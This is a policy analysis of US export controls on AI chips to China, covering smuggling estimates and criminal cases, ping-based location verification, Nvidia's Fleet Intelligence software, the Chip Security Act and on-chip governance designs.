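Moonshot's position is less clear. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had also agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would provide about 640 H100-equivalents, which is useful for experiments but very little for a frontier lab. Outsiders can at least check the forecast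 of slower releases against the dates of Moonshot's next models.

Prices are harder to manipulate than statements. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and that B300 racks had reached $2.8 million on the black market. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. Within a week, B300 rental prices were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

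The scarcity inside China and spare capacity outside it are consistent with the controls stopping a good deal of trade. But one week of prices is weak evidence, and Chinese customers may yet find other ways to rent the same chips.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

China's own government is also keeping Nvidia chips out of the country. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 the US required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. A company that followed both rules could not use an H200 anywhere.

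Beijing later relaxed its position somewhat. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

These limits make the natural experiment even harder to interpret. If a Chinese company lacks H200s in 2026, the cause may be American licensing, a Chinese instruction or both. The limits also suggest Beijing is willing to accept a shortage now to give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market.

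### Slower AI or faster self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the chip controls believe they slow Chinese AI. Critics say the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and deprive American companies of a large market. Both can be true, because the controls may slow Chinese AI before China becomes self-sufficient in chips.

The figures support the first view more strongly for compute than for capability. Huawei's small output follows fairly directly from the limits on machines and memory, and the signs of scarcity are hard to explain if the controls do nothing. But a lag of four months, or even nine, is small given a chip advantage of seven or nine to one. Supporters can reply that the effect on models takes years to appear, since many of the chips behind today's models reached Chinese companies before the rules tightened. They can add that chips also affect how many users a company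 can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure.

The critics are clearly right about the lost market. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Chinese suppliers were expected to have about half of the high-end market in 2026. In its 2026 annual filing, Nvidia called itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. The company has withstood the loss. Geopolitechs notes that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter to July 2025, yet its data-centre compute revenue rose 50% from a year earlier to $33.8 billion.

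The evidence on self-sufficiency is more mixed. Huawei is on course to nearly double its chip output in 2026, and Epoch AI describes how the controls could also improve its software. Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips would find faults in the software, Huawei would fix them, and the better software would attract more labs. CXMT is also expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. But a third of Huawei's chips still need foreign memory, and its total output of compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei has had to postpone exports, so it has not yet taken much of Nvidia's business in other countries.

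China might have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. Its government was subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, and it kept discouraging purchases after Washington offered the H200. IFP concludes that H200 exports would add to China's compute and do little to slow its own chip effort. Critics of the controls could answer that they had already pushed China toward self-sufficiency, because no Chinese buyer can now trust that American supplies will continue. Neither side can prove its case, because there is no way to observe what China would have done without the controls.

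The immediate effect of selling more chips is easier to estimate. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) agrees that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage in the short term. If Washington wants to keep the compute gap, selling chips now in the hope of slowing Huawei later looks like a bad tradeoff, unless Huawei depends on protected demand much more than these estimates suggest.

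## Court cases, trade data and estimates: how many chips are smuggled

China's shortage of AI chips would be worse without smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because smugglers don't report their sales, researchers have to infer the total from criminal cases, trade and procurement records, and the resale market inside China.

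### Criminal cases

The table lists the largest known cases of diversion (the movement of legally sold chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them) and several smaller American ones. The chip counts come from Epoch AI.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men tied to Supermicro (US) | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed (US investigation, no charges announced) | 50,000 | about 111,000 | about $1.7 billion |
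| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore) | about 15,600 | about 15,600 | $390 million |
| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 | 1,776 | $160 million, including attempted exports |
| ALX Solutions (US) | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | no estimate |
| Janford Realtor (US) | 400 | 126 | no estimate |

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men tied to Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) describes an alleged scheme to send the servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. One of the three, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company. In the Hao Global case, Quartz (2026) gives a figure of $160 million for H100 and H200 chips, much more than the 1,776 chips in Epoch AI's count would cost. Epoch AI counts only the chips that the plea deal treats as having reached China.

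Epoch AI's full list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of it. No court has yet ruled on either case. The Supermicro indictment says that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount it explicitly says arrived there is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents rather than 141,000.

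Epoch AI rightly avoids treating the known cases as a minimum, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. The true total is still very likely higher, because the known cases leave out undiscovered schemes. New cases also keep appearing. In November 2026 a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips.

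### The Megaspeed investigation

By November 2025, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is the 50,000 in the table. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage or in transit rather than smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

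The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over and began a criminal investigation.

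Loan documents have since provided more direct evidence. Chinese companies had pledged servers as collateral and registered the serial numbers with China's central bank. New York Times reporters matched these numbers with records on the server makers' websites. They traced nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to three companies connected to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and her family, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the United States does not allow China to buy.

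Four hundred servers hold about 3,200 chips, a small fraction of the missing 50,000. The filings are good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but they don't show who brought the chips in or whether Megaspeed ever owned them.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Malaysian officials are checking whether the company's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). The United States has already put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026).

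### Trade and procurement records

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smaller transactions in public records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The report identifies three ways in which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
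- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership imported chips into Southeast Asia. The main example is Megaspeed, some of whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Evidence of the university purchases came from procurement contracts. Analysts searched them for the names of restricted products, then looked up the buyers and suppliers. The chips were often a small item in a large order, and the sellers were often regional firms with no authorisation from Nvidia. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes a state institute that ordered four A100s for a communications platform, and a university that requested two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded a contract. A contract or tender shows that a buyer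 wanted a chip and expected to get it, but it doesn't always show that the chip arrived.

This method is much better at finding routes than at measuring volume. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.5% as much as the alleged Supermicro scheme. Kondi acknowledges that the findings almost certainly understate the total, because C4ADS could count only chips that the documents named. Its search would miss chips that smugglers described vaguely or falsely.

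National trade statistics can reveal larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. The gap is too large to ignore, but it is not a count of smuggled chips, because two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling. For example, an importer may record where goods were made while the exporter records where they went next.

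### How the models estimate the total

The first detailed public estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that supports stronger enforcement. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) considers two kinds of smuggling: shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large numbers and pass some of them on. The paper gives each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range of plausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates the total, which produces a spread of possible totals. The median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips.

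Epoch AI uses the same technique to make two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The first starts with the chips that have allegedly gone missing outside China:

smuggled compute = alleged amount × share of allegations that are true / share of smuggling that is detected

Epoch AI's middle values are 80% for the accuracy of the allegations and about 25% for the share of smuggling that is detected. Applying both to the whole list of cases gives 282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The model's median is lower, at 530,000, partly because it also discounts doubtful cases such as Megaspeed individually.

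The detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, guided partly by estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. With the same list of cases, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

The other estimate starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Sellers can therefore advertise, and journalists can find them:

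chips smuggled per year = number of sellers × chips per seller / share of the trade that goes through sellers

For 2024, the model assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each would imply about 146,000 smuggled chips. For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

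Epoch AI then combines the two results, giving more weight to the first. The next table compares the combined estimate with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | Range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.0 million | 452,000 |
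| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million | 663,000 |

In the last two rows, the number of H100-equivalents is higher than the number of chips because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as an H100.

The three estimates aren't independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's two methods also draw on some of the same cases. If journalists have badly misjudged the market, all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

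CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions more than a million deliberately slowed Nvidia chips that reached China through grey markets. Figures like this are often repeated, but this one probably includes a lot of legal trade, because Nvidia was allowed to sell such chips to China for much of that time.

### Compared with legal sales and large clusters

Before the April 2025 restriction, China had legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with combined computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is three times that. So smuggling probably gave China more Nvidia compute than H20s did, even though Nvidia had designed the H20 for legal sale there and the H20s outnumbered the smuggled chips.

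Legal sales may overtake smuggling. US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If most of these are H200s, they would provide more compute than all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. But the approved chips may not all be delivered, and Beijing has been limiting purchases.

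Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares the more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 with one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The largest clusters have grown since then. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is now about 45% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, and the top of its range is only slightly more than that site's total. The median is also about eight times the estimated compute at Huawei's Horinger site.

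Smuggled chips are less useful than the same number of chips in a single cluster, because smugglers sell many of them in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand to different buyers, who can't easily combine them for one training run. A few thousand good chips are still valuable for experiments, fine-tuning and serving users. The smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's AI compute, an amount that matters far more to China than its loss does to anyone else.

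### Why so much goes undetected

Middlemen often resell AI chips, so the first seller may know only the next company in the chain. Supermicro says it did no business with the Chinese companies in the loan filings, which may well be true even though those companies ended up with some of its servers. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, so they may never go through US customs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. In 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer can visit a few data centres and compare serial numbers with sales records, but a visit shows only where the chips are that day.

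CNAS put the bureau's 2025 budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for export enforcement. Smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that fines would cover the extra cost. CSIS wants more officers in the countries chips pass through. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks would give investigators more leads but have significant shortcomings.

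More staff would probably find more cases, but finding them may not be enough. The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, and House Democrats have asked whether someone halted the inquiry.

### Nvidia's change of position

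In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Nvidia also argued that its data-centre systems were too large to hide or move easily. According to the later Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers were on their way to China in those weeks.

After the Supermicro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences, as Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports.

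On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public admission of this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had opened by accusing him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

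Huang said that Nvidia had followed the export rules and blamed a complicated supply chain. He said Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)).

The admission has some credibility because it went against Nvidia's commercial interest, but it does little to narrow the estimates. Nvidia's records of which chips it sold and to whom may help more. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and start requiring overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are.

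## Trials and cost models: checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The traditional way is to send an inspector, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few officers abroad. Under recent proposals, the chip would answer a signal sent over the internet, and the delay would be used to calculate the farthest it could be from the sender. Researchers have modelled the cost of such a system in some detail, but they know much less about how often smugglers would fool it.

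### How a delay limits distance

Engineers "ping" a computer to see whether it responds. Ping-based location verification adds a clock to attestation, the procedure in which a chip proves its identity by signing a random number:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
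3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, to make sure that the reply came from the right chip.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for 100 kilometres of distance. But microwave links and hollow fibres carry signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 kilometres instead.

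Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a company says its chips are there too. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 kilometres away.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, over fibre | Farthest at the speed of light in empty space | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
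| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal could reach Shenzhen and return in 10 milliseconds. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or in Singapore behind a congested network. Cable detours and the time the chip needs to sign its reply also add delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, a chip in the next room looks as though it could be 500 kilometres away.

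More landmarks narrow the area. If the chip also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that city. That circle still covers most of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra in Indonesia. Even under good conditions, the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it.

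A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so simple tampering can only make the chip look farther away than it is. To make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract its private key and load the key onto an ordinary computer there, which would then reply in the chip's place.

Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. A training cluster can work without an outside connection, so a regulator would have to treat a chip that stops responding as suspicious. But honest owners also take chips offline, for example to repair them or keep them as spares.

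Satellite positioning is a limited alternative because GPS signals are weak indoors and a determined owner can fake them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that they can still reach one another. This shows that the machines are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

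### Early estimates and demonstrations

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne made the best-known early proposal in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They compared several ways to locate a chip, preferred measuring delays, and estimated the cost at under $1 million, less than the reported black-market price of a single rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

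The engineering also looks manageable. AI chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. Kohls and colleagues (2022) had earlier used network delays to locate computers with a median error of under 100 kilometres.

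Getting a chip to respond when no one is trying to fake its location is the easy part, though. A harder test would give a skilled team some chips, a few months and a reward for making the chips appear to be in the wrong country. The published demonstrations give little indication of how that test would turn out.

### The CSET comparison

The most thorough comparison so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes three mechanisms, so the table has seven rows. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

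| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site and looks at the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in hardware for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals locate the chip | No |
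| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

All five methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. An owner could cheat, for example, by filming servers in the wrong building, or by mailing in a few legal chips while the rest are in another country.

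The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The main reason is probably scale. Inspectors have to travel to each site, and each round of visits costs about as much as the last. A ping system needs software and servers at the start, but can then check every chip daily for very little extra money. Suppose a country has 100,000 controlled chips spread evenly over 50 data centres, and 1% of them have gone missing. Inspectors who visit five sites chosen at random will, on average, find that 100 chips are missing. A ping system that checks all 100,000 but detects only half of the missing ones will find 500.

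The perfect record in 10 million scenarios is less conclusive than it sounds, because the scenarios are combinations of assumptions and nobody has good data on how often smugglers would defeat a ping. If smugglers defeated pings much more often than the model allows, inspections would look better by comparison. The result is more convincing about cost, since it's hard to see how travelling inspectors could become cheaper than software.

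The two methods also do different jobs, since a failed ping is only a lead and somebody still has to find out what happened to the chip. If a system covered a million chips and one in a thousand failed a check for innocent reasons, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms to sort through. CSET therefore recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections to follow up leads. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems rather higher than Brass and Aarne's estimate, though the two studies may not count the same expenses.

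Feldgoise does not expect any method to stop smuggling completely. Location checks would help officials find large smuggling rings and would force smugglers to spend money on evasion. That might deter some of them, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many. Feldgoise also warns that the limits of location verification have received too little attention.

Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in Shanghai rents it over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things that a regulator might want to verify: where the chip is, who has access to it and what they are doing with it. A ping helps only with the first. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on the user's identity, so officials will still need customer records to enforce it.

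Resale also makes it harder to decide who should report a missing chip. If each reseller had to report on its own stock, a dishonest one could say nothing. CSET wants a single body to know the intended location of each chip and to report any chip that is elsewhere, even after several sales. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or an outside organisation. CSET also wants an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the servers, so that no company with an interest in the result controls the measurements. It suggests letting companies choose their own method at first, and making one compulsory only after a testing period.

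### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location verification software went from a private demonstration to a requirement for some customers in about a year. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this limited its value against smugglers, who would presumably choose not to.

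The software, called Fleet Intelligence, includes a small program on the customer's server that sends readings from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Besides locating its chips, the customer can see them all on one screen, monitor their condition and use attestation to check that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can examine it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorised place.

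In early November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites itself.

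Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a useful trial but a small one, since that number is less than 2% of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

As Voltgrid News notes, the announcement gives no starting date, doesn't list the chips it applies to and doesn't explain what happens to a company that refuses. It also mentions only neoclouds, so a smuggler who buys servers through a front company that claims to be in another business might never have to install the software.

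Another gap is that, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation in this system only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while most of the servers in the Chinese loan filings had older chips. Delay-based checks have been demonstrated on H100s, so the limit may be in Nvidia's software rather than in the chips.

Fleet Intelligence also differs from the system CSET recommends because Nvidia runs the servers. This gives Nvidia a conflict of interest, since it would lose sales if it discovered that a large customer was diverting chips. It now has stronger reasons to look for diversion, including a criminal investigation of one former customer and an angry Senate committee, but an independent operator would not have the conflict.

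Customers' reactions are hard to gauge so soon. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get chips.

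### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change or drop its own requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to CSIS, the original bill would cover chips and computers under export entries 3A090 and 4A090 and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

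The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision. Within one year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must require every covered product to have a "chip security mechanism" when it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

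The definition is much broader than compulsory tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies and pings. Pings are the strictest option, and the Commerce Department would choose which to use. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. A cautious department could therefore comply with the law without requiring any pings.

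Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that owners might be able to predict the "periodic" inspections the bill calls for. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day or move suspicious equipment away, so inspections ought to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear materials. Rehman also objects that the one-year deadline is longer than in the 2025 version, but one year is a maximum and the department could act sooner.

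The bill does not authorise officials to switch chips off. It excludes kill switches and geofencing (a lock that stops a device from working outside a set area), according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill. This greatly improved the Act's chances, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. All three bills were still in the agreed text that negotiators released on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. On 9 December it still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers,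 according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The one-year deadline and the list of mechanisms come from the March version, which negotiators were free to change.

### Objections from the industry and foreign buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review (12 November 2026) that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this".

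This is one side's memory of private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. But less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require a whole class of customers to use location software. The claim that location checks are infeasible is now hard to defend, at least for new Nvidia chips whose owners cooperate, though it is still fair to call the checks untested against people who are trying to cheat.

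Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would not work at scale and that a chip's location is a poor guide to who is using it. The second point is correct, and it also applies to an inspector's visit. It is a reason to combine location checks with customer checks, but not a strong reason to do without location checks, since investigators often need to establish that a chip is in China.

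Another worry is that foreign customers won't want American chips that report their location. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track ai chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. CSIS also warns that buyers may turn to other suppliers.

Buyers have few other suppliers for now, since Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. But a government planning a national computing centre may think further ahead. It might accept location checks now and still put money into alternatives, and sales figures wouldn't show this for years. The risk is probably smallest if the system collects very little information and an independent body runs it.

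### The backdoor dispute

China made a more serious accusation on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Only weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume.

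Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that also rejected kill switches and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. When Nvidia confirmed its location software that December, it again said there was no kill switch, Wccftech reported.

The comparison with the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to read private calls, fits a kill switch better than a ping. A reply to a ping contains a signed random number, which the landmark can use to identify the chip and estimate its distance. The Center for AI Safety says such a system would not reveal what model a chip is training or what data it is processing. It adds that data-centre operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which is far more intrusive.

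That answers the complaint about spying, but not the one about control. If a firmware update can add a location check to a chip, a later update could add a lock. The Chip Security Act would exclude kill switches, but Congress could later change the law. Some advocates do envision such controls. The IAPS paper suggests that regulators could remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places once suitable mechanisms exist.

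Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Its suspicion would be easier to dismiss if foreign buyers could examine the firmware. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on the customer's server, but this doesn't let buyers check everything that runs inside the chip.

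## Engineering studies: chips that measure, license or limit their own use

A location check may show that a chip is in Malaysia, but the owner can still train any model on it or rent it to anyone. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that would count their own operations, slow down without a licence, or exchange data quickly only with approved neighbouring chips. The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would add a second processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules.

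| Design | Addition to the chip | What it records or blocks | Who holds the keys | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | A protected counter | Records the number of operations | Each chip signs its count with its own private key | The count is missing or wrong, but the chip keeps working |
| Offline licensing | A licence check in the firmware or circuits | Slows or blocks work without a valid licence | A regulator or the manufacturer signs the licences | The chip slows sharply or stops |
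| Fixed set | A check on the chip's connections | Blocks fast links to chips outside an approved group | Each chip has an identity key, and a regulator may approve changes | The chip shuts down if it detects an unapproved change |
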